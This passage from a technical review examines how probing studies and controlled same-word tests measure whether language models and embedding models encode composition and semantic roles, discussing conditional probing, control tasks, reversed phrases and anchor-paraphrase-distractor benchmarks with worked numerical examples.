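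A linear classifier can still get three of the four sentences right, but it incurs a large penalty on the fourth. With margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3, the average penalty is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. If Perf measured accuracy instead of bits, the same kind of probe could show a conditional gain of 25 points.

The next table extends the calculation to other representations, with the baseline still containing only word order. Each entry is in bits.

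| What the representation records | Subtraction, log-linear | Subtraction, hidden layer | Conditioning, log-linear | Conditioning, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word order and voice, separately | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The role itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the probe has a hidden layer, conditional probing attributes a full bit of information about who helped whom to a bag-of-words average, although no probe could recover the role from the average alone. This is correct in the sense that the average indicates whether the sentence is active or passive, which is what someone who knows the word order still needs, but the probe does the work of combining voice with word order. With a log-linear probe, the method attributes the bit to a representation only if the encoder has already combined them. The choice of probe therefore determines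 whether composition by the probe counts as information in the representation.

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular set of functions, and say that the reasons for choosing one should come from outside the theory. For a test of composition, the calculation suggests including both word order and voice in the baseline and using a log-linear probe. The baseline alone then provides 0 bits about the role, and only a representation of the role adds anything. A probe with a hidden layer could already determine the role from the same baseline, so even a perfect representation of the role would add nothing.

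A log-linear probe would not have suited the 2018 role task because the noun and verb changed from item to item. Keeping them the same would have brought back cue phrases such as "by the professor".

In a real model, too, the result depends on how the probe can combine information. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. Garg used a baseline that records who placed each disc but not its later colour changes. When linear probes predicted whether a square was black, white or empty, adding the model's activations to the baseline left accuracy at about 77%. When they predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, adding the activations raised accuracy from 81% to 99%.

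The two sets of labels differ only in whose turn it is. Colour is the exclusive or of ownership and turn, so a linear probe can't compute it from the two separately. A nonlinear probe on the activations alone predicted colour with 89% accuracy, so the linear probe's lack of improvement didn't mean the information was missing.

### Can an embedding hold more than its sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate mutual information, with no limit on the probe's complexity. By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from a sentence can carry more information about a property than the sentence does. If the encoder also gives every sentence different vectors, as they assume BERT does, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about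 English rather than about BERT.

This view also favours large probes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with splitting a probe's average penalty into three parts:

penalty = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*Y*; *R*) + probe error

The data determine the entropy of the labels, *H*(*Y*), and the representation determines the mutual information, *I*(*Y*; *R*). A better probe reduces only the error, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. On this account, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

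If an encoder gives each of the four sentences a different vector, its vectors have 1 bit of mutual information with the role. A bag-of-words average loses the word order, so it has 0 bits. Mutual information can therefore distinguish an average from a transformer, but it can't distinguish a transformer that has computed the roles from one that has only preserved the words and their order.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors in eleven languages. They estimated that BERT's vectors contained more information about part of speech in only five of them, and that BERT's largest advantage on grammatical relations was 12%, in English. In Turkish, the estimated information about part of speech was 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText. The true difference can't be negative if the words can be recovered from BERT's vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues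 attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of recovering the words with limited training data. They conclude that researchers should define how easily a probe can extract a property.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that this experiment used baselined probing, which trains separate probes on the representation and the baseline and subtracts the baseline's score. Conditional probing might therefore have found contextual information in BERT even where the baseline scored higher.

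They reply to the larger argument with an example from Xu and colleagues. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. The plain text is more useful to any realistic reader, and decrypting the message makes its topic easier to predict. Likewise, a function that assigns each sentence a unique integer preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, but nobody would expect a simple probe to identify a sentence's agent from its integer.

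V-information can increase in this way without contradicting the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The reply is convincing for tests of composition, because the sentence always determines who helped whom and the tests measure whether the encoder has made this available to a simple probe. However, every result holds only for a stated set of functions.

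### Two control tasks from 2026

Researchers still use control labels to test whether a probe relies on a nuisance variable. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) examined the language model Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a much longer one that is mostly zeros. A probe on these vectors identified parts of speech with 88% accuracy. When each word type had a random tag instead, accuracy fell to 54%. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

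But their own word baseline also scored 88%, so subtracting it leaves nothing. This baseline is a probe on the model's input embeddings, which are the same for a token in every sentence. The two results are compatible because real tags follow patterns that carry over between similar words, while a probe has to memorise random tags one word at a time. The 34-point gap therefore shows that the probe did more than memorise arbitrary labels, but not that it used the context.

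Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took a model's activations at each step of its written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Linear probes predicted whether this would produce the correct answer, with a mean AUC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B over 25 tasks. They controlled for position in the chain of reasoning because activations from early steps produce correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

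In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave every activation at a given position the same random label, and the mean AUC was 0.615. In the other, they shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the link between an activation and its own outcome. The mean AUC was 0.552, leaving a selectivity of 0.284. The corresponding selectivity for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.263.

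Shuffling is the better control for a confound because it leaves the labels as predictable from position as before. The same method would work for part of speech, with each word's true tags shuffled among its occurrences. "The" would keep its usual tag, and "help" would still be tagged sometimes as a noun and sometimes as a verb, but regardless of how the sentence used it. On Bondielli and colleagues' data, this control would probably score much closer to the input embeddings' 88% than to 54%.

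## Same words, different meaning in transformer models (2020 to 2025)

Control tasks and conditional probing estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the words. Another approach is to choose texts that contain the same words but differ in meaning, so any difference between their vectors must come from word order or composition.

The 2018 role probes already relied on keeping the words the same while changing the meaning. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers also used this method to test how similar a transformer's vectors are for texts with the same or different meanings. Similarity depended mostly on the words and grammatical form rather than the meaning. But a probe can still easily read a property that has little effect on similarity.

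### Two-word phrases in reverse

In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) began with two-word phrases, the shortest texts that involve composition. They used BiRD, a set of 3,345 phrase pairs with human similarity ratings from 0 to 1. "Average person" has a rating of 0.724 with "ordinary citizen" and 0.255 with "country". For five transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa), they correlated the cosine between the two phrases' vectors with the human ratings.

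They did this at every layer and for five ways of representing a phrase, including averaging the vectors of its tokens and taking the vector of the CLS token, a special input token that many applications use to represent the whole text. On the full dataset, averaging gave the highest correlations. In every model except DistilBERT, these correlations peaked at the first layer, where the network has had little opportunity to combine the words.

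The controlled test used only the 410 pairs that contain the same two words in opposite orders.

| Phrase | Reversed phrase | Human similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| adult female | female adult | 0.812 |
| arms control | control arms | 0.473 |
| law school | school law | 0.382 |

A bag-of-words average gives all 410 pairs a cosine of exactly 1, so it cannot show that "female adult" is a better match for "adult female" than "school law" is for "law school". The transformers' correlations with the ratings fell sharply on these pairs, often to about zero. Putting the phrases into Wikipedia sentences helped, but the highest correlation was still below 0.3, so cosine accounted for less than 9% of the variance in the ratings.

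Some of this fall may be a statistical effect. Reversed phrases probably vary less in their ratings than the full set, which also includes unrelated phrases, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. The CLS tokens of RoBERTa and DistilBERT were exceptions, with comparatively strong correlations in later layers. Yu and Ettinger suggest that DistilBERT's CLS token may contain some real compositional information.

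Cosine might be too crude a measure, so Yu and Ettinger also trained a classifier with one hidden layer to recognise paraphrases from the two phrases' vectors. It did very well when the negative examples were random phrases. There were too few reversed phrases to train a classifier, so they then fixed the word overlap at exactly 50% for every pair. For example, "communication infrastructure" has "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and "data infrastructure" as a negative example. Accuracy dropped to slightly above 50%, and adding sentence context raised the best score only to about 60%.

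This second result is harder to interpret as a failure of composition. A reader could find the paraphrase without composition, just by comparing "communication" with "telecommunications" and "data". The classifier evidently made little use of such word similarities either, so the classifier or its training set of roughly 8,800 pairs may partly explain the low accuracy.

The models did well on an older test of composition, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". But "horse" alone suggests "gallop". Across models and layers, the results resembled those of the uncontrolled tests, and Yu and Ettinger warn that this test may have the same weakness. They could not filter its items for lexical cues because it has only four sets.

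### An order cue in scrambled paraphrases

A model might learn to compose if its training required it to distinguish texts with nearly the same words. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, tested this by fine-tuning (further training) the same five models on PAWS-QQP, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Its creators made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. The task is to decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases, and models not trained on such data score below 40%.

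Fine-tuning raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP to between 80% and 91%, but composition did not improve. Correlations on the reversed phrases fell slightly at many layers in most of the models. They rose mainly in XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet, mostly where the original correlation had been negative. Accuracy on paraphrases with 50% overlap stayed barely above chance.

Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models were using the distance between a swapped word's two positions. They divided this distance by the length of the longer sentence:

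relative swap distance = |position in sentence 1 − position in sentence 2| / max(*l*₁, *l*₂)

Here *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the sentence lengths. In one non-paraphrase pair, "specific" is the fourth token of the first sentence and the eighth of the second. The longer sentence has 14 tokens, counting punctuation, so the relative distance is 4/14, or about 0.29.

Swaps tended to be shorter in paraphrases than in non-paraphrases, and the fine-tuned models' predictions showed a similar pattern. A linear classifier given only the relative swap distance was right 71.34% of the time. Fine-tuned BERT scored 80.13% and XLM-RoBERTa, the best model, 91.18%.

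The 71.34% accuracy needs to be compared with a majority-class baseline. PAWS-QQP has many more non-paraphrases than paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score well above 50%, perhaps close to 71%. The relation between distance and label is therefore better evidence of the cue than the classifier's accuracy. The cue also can't account for everything the best models learned, since they scored about 20 points higher than this classifier. Still, controlling word content had left a cue in the word order.

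Training on sentiment gave a slightly better result. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases, including phrases nested inside longer ones. Fine-tuning on these labels raised BERT's highest correlation on the reversed phrases from about 0.2 to 0.39. Most of the gain was in the CLS token at the fourth layer.

To find out where the gain came from, Yu and Ettinger trained BERT separately on phrases of each length from two to six words. Among the single lengths, two-word phrases gave the largest gain and six-word phrases the smallest, but the full mixture worked best. RoBERTa, however, did worse on the reversed phrases after either kind of fine-tuning, while its correlations on the full dataset improved. This suggests that it had retained more about the words and less about their combination.

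### Reversed sentences and human ratings

Denning and colleagues applied the same kind of control to whole sentences. They rewrote each of their 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", in four ways, changing the construction, the roles, both or neither.

| Version | Same roles as the base? | Cosine with the base, all four models | Human similarity to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
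| The author saved the lawyer | No | Highest | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | Second | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Third | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | Lowest | Low |

The first two rows make the most informative comparison because both versions keep the base sentence's nouns and verb. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the reversed sentence had a higher cosine with the base sentence than the passive did, although only the passive has the same meaning. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where the estimated chance of finding it in a new set of sentences was still between 77% and 91%. The result held across layers, and averaging over all the tokens did not change it qualitatively.

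People gave the opposite ranking. Denning and colleagues analysed similarity ratings from 117 participants, who did not know that the study was about roles. Participants rated the passive about as high as the near-synonyms, and the reversed sentence about as low as the version with everything changed.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than roles do, but vocabulary could also explain the results. The reversed sentence contains the same words as the base, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by". A bag-of-words average would therefore give the reversed sentence a cosine of 1 with the base and the passive a somewhat lower one. It would probably rank the near-synonyms third and the synonyms with "was" and "by" last. All four models show this same order.

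The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of syntax from the effect of two extra words, but it does show that any influence of the roles was too weak to outweigh both. The results also come from older models: BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019), and Llama 2 and Persimmon (both 2023). Denning and colleagues used versions trained only on word prediction to test whether such training is enough to produce human-like representations of roles.

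### Roles in hidden units and attention heads

Cosine compares whole vectors, so it could miss a role that only a few hidden units (the individual numbers in a layer's vector) encode. For their second experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set has twelve constructions, from the plain active "The man gave the woman the milk" to a passive version that opens with "It was the milk". Each construction appears twice, once with each person as the giver, making 1,200 sentences.

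The constructions vary in three features: whether the sentence is active or passive, whether it uses "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and whether it is plain or has a phrase moved to the front with "it was". When two sentences differed in only one feature, cosines in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon were higher for pairs with matching roles, while BERT showed no reliable difference. When the sentences differed in two or three features, the advantage for matching roles disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2. Human ratings were higher for pairs with matching roles whether the sentences differed in one, two or three features.

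When no feature differed, all four models gave higher cosines to pairs with opposite roles than to pairs with the same roles. That is less surprising, because two sentences with opposite roles can have exactly the same words and construction, whereas two different sentences with the same roles must differ in some other way, such as which phrase follows "it was".

To search for roles in subsets of units, Denning and colleagues subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to predict whether the roles matched. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test constructions. Most accuracies were below 60%. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy on different constructions ranged from 32% to 99.5%. If the classifier had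 found a general representation of roles, its accuracy would not vary so much.

This is a less direct test than asking who the giver is in a single sentence. Suppose one unit is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if the roles match, and 2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2, so it would get at most 75% of a balanced set right unless the pairs followed a consistent order. Some scores were well above 75%, so the pairs probably did follow one. A role probe on single sentences would have avoided the problem.

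The results were better for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's vector draws on the others. Denning and colleagues could test only BERT, because the method requires a model in which words attend to later words as well as earlier ones. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they recorded ten attention weights between the verb and the three nouns and trained classifiers on them. Several heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80% regardless of how many grammatical features differed.

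In this head, for most of the constructions, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and the recipient attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient. BERT can therefore extract roles even though they have little influence on its CLS vector. However, the researchers had already identified the verb and nouns when they arranged the attention weights, so the classifier's task was easier than finding roles in a single sentence vector.

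Denning and colleagues compare the head's 79% with a human figure of 70.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the percentage of participants who rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than one with opposite roles. Nobody asked the participants who the giver was, and they could probably have identified the giver more often than their similarity ratings suggest.

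Other probing work does find role information in the hidden units of GPT-2. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each layer of the frozen model and found that role information peaked at 92% of the depth in the small version and 71% in the medium one. In Pythia, the peak came earlier, but it moved from 17% to 42% of the depth as the model grew from 70 million to 410 million parameters. The choice of layer and probe can therefore affect whether a model appears to represent roles.

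### Cosine similarity and what a probe can read

A probe may be able to read roles from sentence vectors even when roles don't dominate the similarity between those vectors. Suppose, for example, that a sentence vector has three numbers. The first is always 10 for sentences about a lawyer, an author and saving. The second is 2 for an active sentence and −2 for a passive one. The third is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is.

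| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (10, 2, 1) | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (10, −2, 1) | 97/105 = 0.92 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (10, 2, −1) | 103/105 = 0.98 |

The reversed sentence has the higher cosine, as in the four models. But a linear probe can identify the agent every time from the third number. The role affects the cosine less than the construction does only because the number encoding the role is smaller.

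Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found a similar separation in real models. For each sentence, they took three vectors from the same model (the average of the sentence's tokens, the CLS token and a randomly chosen token) and measured the cosines between them. In Electra and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, the CLS vector was almost orthogonal to the average, with a cosine close to zero.

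They then tested whether the vectors revealed a sentence's structure. Their 4,004 English sentences each have a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. Each noun phrase can be singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject. This gives 14 patterns: 2 without a prepositional phrase, 4 with one and 8 with two.

Nastase and Merlo trained a network to compress each 768-number vector to five numbers, then use those five to produce a new vector. The new vector had to be closer to the vector of another sentence with the same pattern than to those of seven sentences with different patterns. This worked very well for BERT and Electra with all three kinds of vector. A network trained on one kind also worked on the others, even in Electra, where the different kinds are nearly orthogonal, so they must encode the structure in much the same way.

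This is possible because cosine depends on all the numbers in a vector, while a probe can use just a few. If the average is (10, 0, *s*) and the CLS vector is (0, 10, *s*), where *s* is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, their cosine is only 1/101, but the same probe can recover *s* from both.

High cosines were also a poor guide, since RoBERTa's three vectors were close together but performed very differently on a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. DeBERTa was an exception to the structural result. The network failed to detect sentence structure in its vectors, although they did well on the benchmark's syntactic and semantic tasks. Nastase and Merlo suggest that this may be because DeBERTa treats content and position separately.

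Their structural test covers phrases and grammatical number, but doesn't directly test roles. For newer models, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The probes did very well on ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The nouns came from a list of 77 occupations, any of which could be subject or object. A perfect bag-of-words probe could find the two nouns but would have to guess which was the subject, and would be right only half the time. But the word order was again fixed, so the probes could have relied on either role or position.

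Dawlah and colleagues separated a noun's role from its position in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, but their results depend on whether the probes had seen the noun pairs in training. At the sentence's final token, linear probes were 97.5% to 98.9% accurate on pairs seen in training, such as "doctor" and "nurse", but 28.3% accurate on new pairs. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the final token's vector does not indicate which noun of an unfamiliar pair the probe should classify. At the noun's own token, which avoids this problem, accuracy on new pairs was 59.4% for Qwen. These results are strong evidence that a probe can read who did what for familiar nouns, but much weaker evidence of an agent direction that works for any noun.

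### Facts found by order of mention

All these tests control for word order, because a probe might use it in place of meaning. But a model may use order to keep track of relations. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied how language models find a fact in a short list, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." When asked what Bob eats, the model could look for the fact about Bob or for the second fact.

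Zhou recorded the model's hidden state after the question and before the answer, and proposed that in the middle layers it has a simple form:

*h*(*C*, *q*) = *c* + *a*ₚ + ε

Here *C* is the list of facts, *q* is the question, and *c* is a part that all questions about the same list share. The vector *a*ₚ is an address for the *p*-th fact, the same for every list, and ε is a small error. Changing the question from the first fact to the second should therefore add *a*₂ − *a*₁, whatever the names or foods in the list. If the two facts swap places, the same change of question should add *a*₁ − *a*₂.

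Zhou found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The change in state for new names had an average cosine between 0.88 and 0.93 with the average change from other lists. Reversing the facts gave cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. The same two people appeared in the question each time, so a representation based on their names would not have reversed.

The next experiment tested whether the models use these addresses. Zhou took the average change between two positions and added it to the hidden state for a question about a new list of four facts. If the list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, and the question is about Petra, adding the average change from the first position to the second should make the model answer "amaranth". Across the twelve changes between four positions, the answer contained the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen, 53.9%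 for Gemma and 36.2% for Llama. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

The addresses follow the order of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person mentioned but belongs to the second fact. In every model, the hidden states for questions about such texts were closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer 65.3% of the time, while one chosen by the order of names never did. Order of mention is thus slightly more abstract than word order, because it depends on where one fact ends and the next begins.

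For sentences like "Alice loves Bob", the hidden state also reflected whether the question asked for the person who loves or the person loved. Averages for each combination of fact and role accounted for 65% to 82% of the variation between questions on new lists. The model can therefore represent a relation partly by its place in the text and partly by the role the question asks about.

The evidence is mainly from short, templated lists, and the method worked less well in paragraphs, with success rates of 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama. The hidden states also depend on a question, whereas an encoder computes a sentence embedding in advance. Still, Zhou's intervention changes how one should use an order baseline, because conditional probing with order of mention in the baseline would not count these addresses toward the representation's score, although the model uses them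 to retrieve what Bob eats.

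## Word overlap in current embedding models (Rizwan and colleagues, 2026)

Embedding models are trained for sentence similarity, unlike the four models that Denning and colleagues compared, so shared words might mislead them less. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of shared words at every layer of recent language models and embedding models. The embedding models almost always matched a text with its paraphrase when the competing text was about a different person or place. They did much worse when the competing text differed only in an attribute or a relation.

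### Anchor, paraphrase and distractor

Each test item has an anchor, a paraphrase of it in different words, and a distractor that reuses the anchor's words but means something else. One item comes from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions.

| Text | Caption |
|---|---|
| Anchor | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake. |
| Paraphrase | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon. |
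| Distractor | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. |

An encoder succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are the closest of the three possible pairs. For layer *ℓ* and *N* items, the success rate is

SR(*ℓ*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[dist(*a*, *p*) < min{dist(*a*, *d*), dist(*p*, *d*)}]

where *a*, *p* and *d* are the anchor, paraphrase and distractor, and **1**[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Rizwan and colleagues scaled every embedding to norm 1 before measuring distances. The squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine, so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance.

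If the order of the three distances were random, each pair would be the closest a third of the time, so the chance level is 33.3%, not 50%. An encoder can easily do worse, for example if its embedding only counts how often each word occurs.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and paraphrase | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Anchor and distractor | 1 | 0 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 0.79 | 0.64 |

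The anchor and the distractor contain the same ten words, so a word-count encoder puts them at distance zero and fails, as it does on every item of this kind. Guessing would succeed more often than that, so a success rate well below one third means that the distractor is systematically too close to one of the other texts.

That text will usually be the anchor, but the formula also counts a failure when the paraphrase is closer to the distractor than to the anchor. This could happen with the captions above, since the paraphrase and the distractor both begin with a child who looks at something.

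### Results by layer and by type of edit

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). They also tested two embedding models: Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is causal, and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which adapts Gemma 3 so that tokens can also attend to later ones. They used 4,752 items from SugarCrepe++ and 5,000 from CounterFact, a dataset of unfinished factual statements. Each CounterFact item gave 25 combinations of paraphrase and distractor, for 125,000 comparisons in total.

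With mean pooling, success in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. With last-token pooling, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. In the second half, the instruction-tuned models improved faster, but their upper layers still often failed on SugarCrepe++.

The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but this is weak evidence that they don't rely on word overlap. In one item, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor shares three of its five words with the paraphrase and only two with the distractor, so plain word counts get this item right. An encoder can do well on such items by matching names.

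The same example suggests one reason last-token pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling on CounterFact. The anchor and the distractor both end in "originally from", and the vector of the final "from" may reflect the place name that would come next more than the person. Rizwan and colleagues likewise suggest that a single token's vector reflects too little of the rest of the sentence.

SugarCrepe++ is harder. The embedding models did best when the distractor replaced an object, and struggled when it changed only a relation or an attribute such as colour. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the same success criterion to earlier embedding models, with the results below. The human figures come from four graduate students who picked out the caption with a different meaning.

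| Edit | BGE-small | Sentence-T5-xl | E5-Mistral-7B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 94.2% | 91.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Replace an attribute | 75.0% | 75.4% | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Replace a relation | 75.5% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| Swap two attributes | 24.0% | 49.3% | 37.8% | 93.3% |
| Swap two objects | 15.5% | 47.4% | 33.5% | 96.7% |

Scores drop most between replaced words and swapped words. A replacement adds a new word, such as "closed" for "open" in a caption about pizza boxes, and an encoder can detect this without composition. A swap usually adds no new word. BGE-small scored 15.5% on swapped objects, which is about half the chance level and, with 245 items, almost six standard errors below it. E5-Mistral-7B, which is more than 200 times larger, only reached chance.

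Other tests of this kind differ on which edits are hardest. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models failed more often on negation than on swapped roles (29% against 21%), and failed least often when a word was replaced with a more general one. *ALEE* (2026), which covers many languages, found negation the easiest edit and the others about equally hard, though no model was perfect. The ranking evidently depends on the models and on how the researchers wrote the edits.

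### Reading each token from its hidden state

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a probe to identify each token from its own vector. For the vector *h* of one token at a given layer, the probe computes

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

and compares *z* with the model's input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest cosine gives the probe's answer. *W* and *b* are the only parts that change the vector, and each layer has its own. Training starts with *W* as the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, and a small penalty discourages large departures from it. The texts were 50-token passages from Wikipedia.

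A sentence-level word-content probe has only one vector for the whole sentence, so the two scores can differ in either direction. A token's vector may identify the token perfectly, but averaging can dilute this information until a sentence-level probe can't recover it. Conversely, the vector at "spoon" may no longer identify the word, while later tokens' vectors still carry information about it that would be included in the average.

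The token probe did very well in the earliest layers and worst in roughly the middle half of the network. Its performance partly recovered in later layers, then declined again near the output. Failures on CounterFact and SugarCrepe++ were most frequent in the same middle layers. If shared words mislead an encoder because its vectors preserve them so well, there should have been fewer failures in the layers where the probe had the most trouble identifying the words.

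But a low score on a surface probe doesn't show that surface form has stopped affecting distances. Suppose a layer gives "spoon" the same vector as nine other equally common words. No probe can then identify the right word more than 10% of the time. The anchor about the spoon and the cupcake still has the same words as its distractor, so their average vectors are identical and the distance between them remains zero.

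More failures may also reflect a weaker effect of meaning rather than a stronger effect of words. Rizwan and colleagues found some evidence for this on the MTEB benchmark, where scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also tended to dip or stall in the middle layers, though clustering and reranking scores did not. They describe these layers as a transition in which vectors represent both wording and meaning poorly. If neither had any effect, the success rate would approach one third, whereas a strong effect of shared words could push it towards zero.

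*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides a check that is only partly independent, because Subramani also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the word's vector in English text.

| Model | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
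| GPT-2 XL | 90.6% | 82.7% | 73.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

Li and Subramani summarise the trend as a decline with depth. That fits BERT and GPT-2, but Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 show the same dip and partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found, while Llama 3 barely dips.

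Rizwan and colleagues also ran a control task with a random label for each word form. Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, was low, at 3.6 points in Gemma 2's first layer and 13.6 halfway through. They infer that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But low selectivity is almost inevitable here, because identifying a word's dictionary form depends mainly on recognising the word. The control accuracy is more informative. Calculated from the real scores and selectivity, it was 90.8% in the first layer, 55.8% halfway and 63.1% at three quarters of the depth, so arbitrary labels for words were also hardest to recover in the middle.

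Unusually large activations might explain a mid-layer dip in some models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. A few values this large can largely determine a cosine similarity and hide differences in both wording and meaning. This explanation is less likely for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, since activations in the earlier Llama and Gemma models did not collapse into a few directions.

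Rizwan and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the middle layers compress a text's token vectors into fewer directions. Their measure of this, prompt entropy, fell in the middle layers of most models but stayed roughly constant in KaLM, which showed a similar dip in performance.

### Are the distractors too similar in meaning?

A child who looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake is in much the same scene as a child who looks at a cupcake and holds a spoon. An encoder that places the two captions close together may be representing a real similarity, and someone searching for pictures of children with cupcakes would probably want both. Some of the failures may therefore reflect graded similarity between scenes rather than an error in handling word order.

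This explains why the distractor is close to the anchor, but not why it is closer than a paraphrase. Dumpala and colleagues distinguish equivalent sentences, where each follows from the other, from sentences that only share a topic. People made this distinction in at least 93% of cases for every type of edit. They knew that one caption was wrong, which made the task easier than rating similarity. But participants in Denning and colleagues' study who gave only similarity ratings also rated a passive with the same roles as much more similar than a reversed sentence.

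The objection is still reasonable for some items, because the paraphrases aren't always exact. "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" becomes "The building contains the parked motorcycle", which shifts the emphasis from the motorcycle to the building. An encoder sensitive to emphasis could prefer the distractor, in which the motorcycle is outside, even if it doesn't rely on words alone.

Rizwan and colleagues ran another experiment in which similarity of meaning is less likely to explain high scores. A language model wrote distractors for 500 news articles that reused each article's words but were supposed to be about a completely different subject. BERTScore, a standard measure of summary quality, rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. However, BERTScore matches individual token vectors, so repeated words raise its scores more directly than they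 raise the similarity between sentence embeddings.

Rizwan and colleagues also edited facts stored in Llama 3 8B and then prompted it for unrelated facts, wording each prompt in two ways. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited statement and 49.3% of prompts with the same meaning in other words. Wording therefore had an effect separate from meaning, though this experiment measured the model's predictions rather than distances between embeddings.

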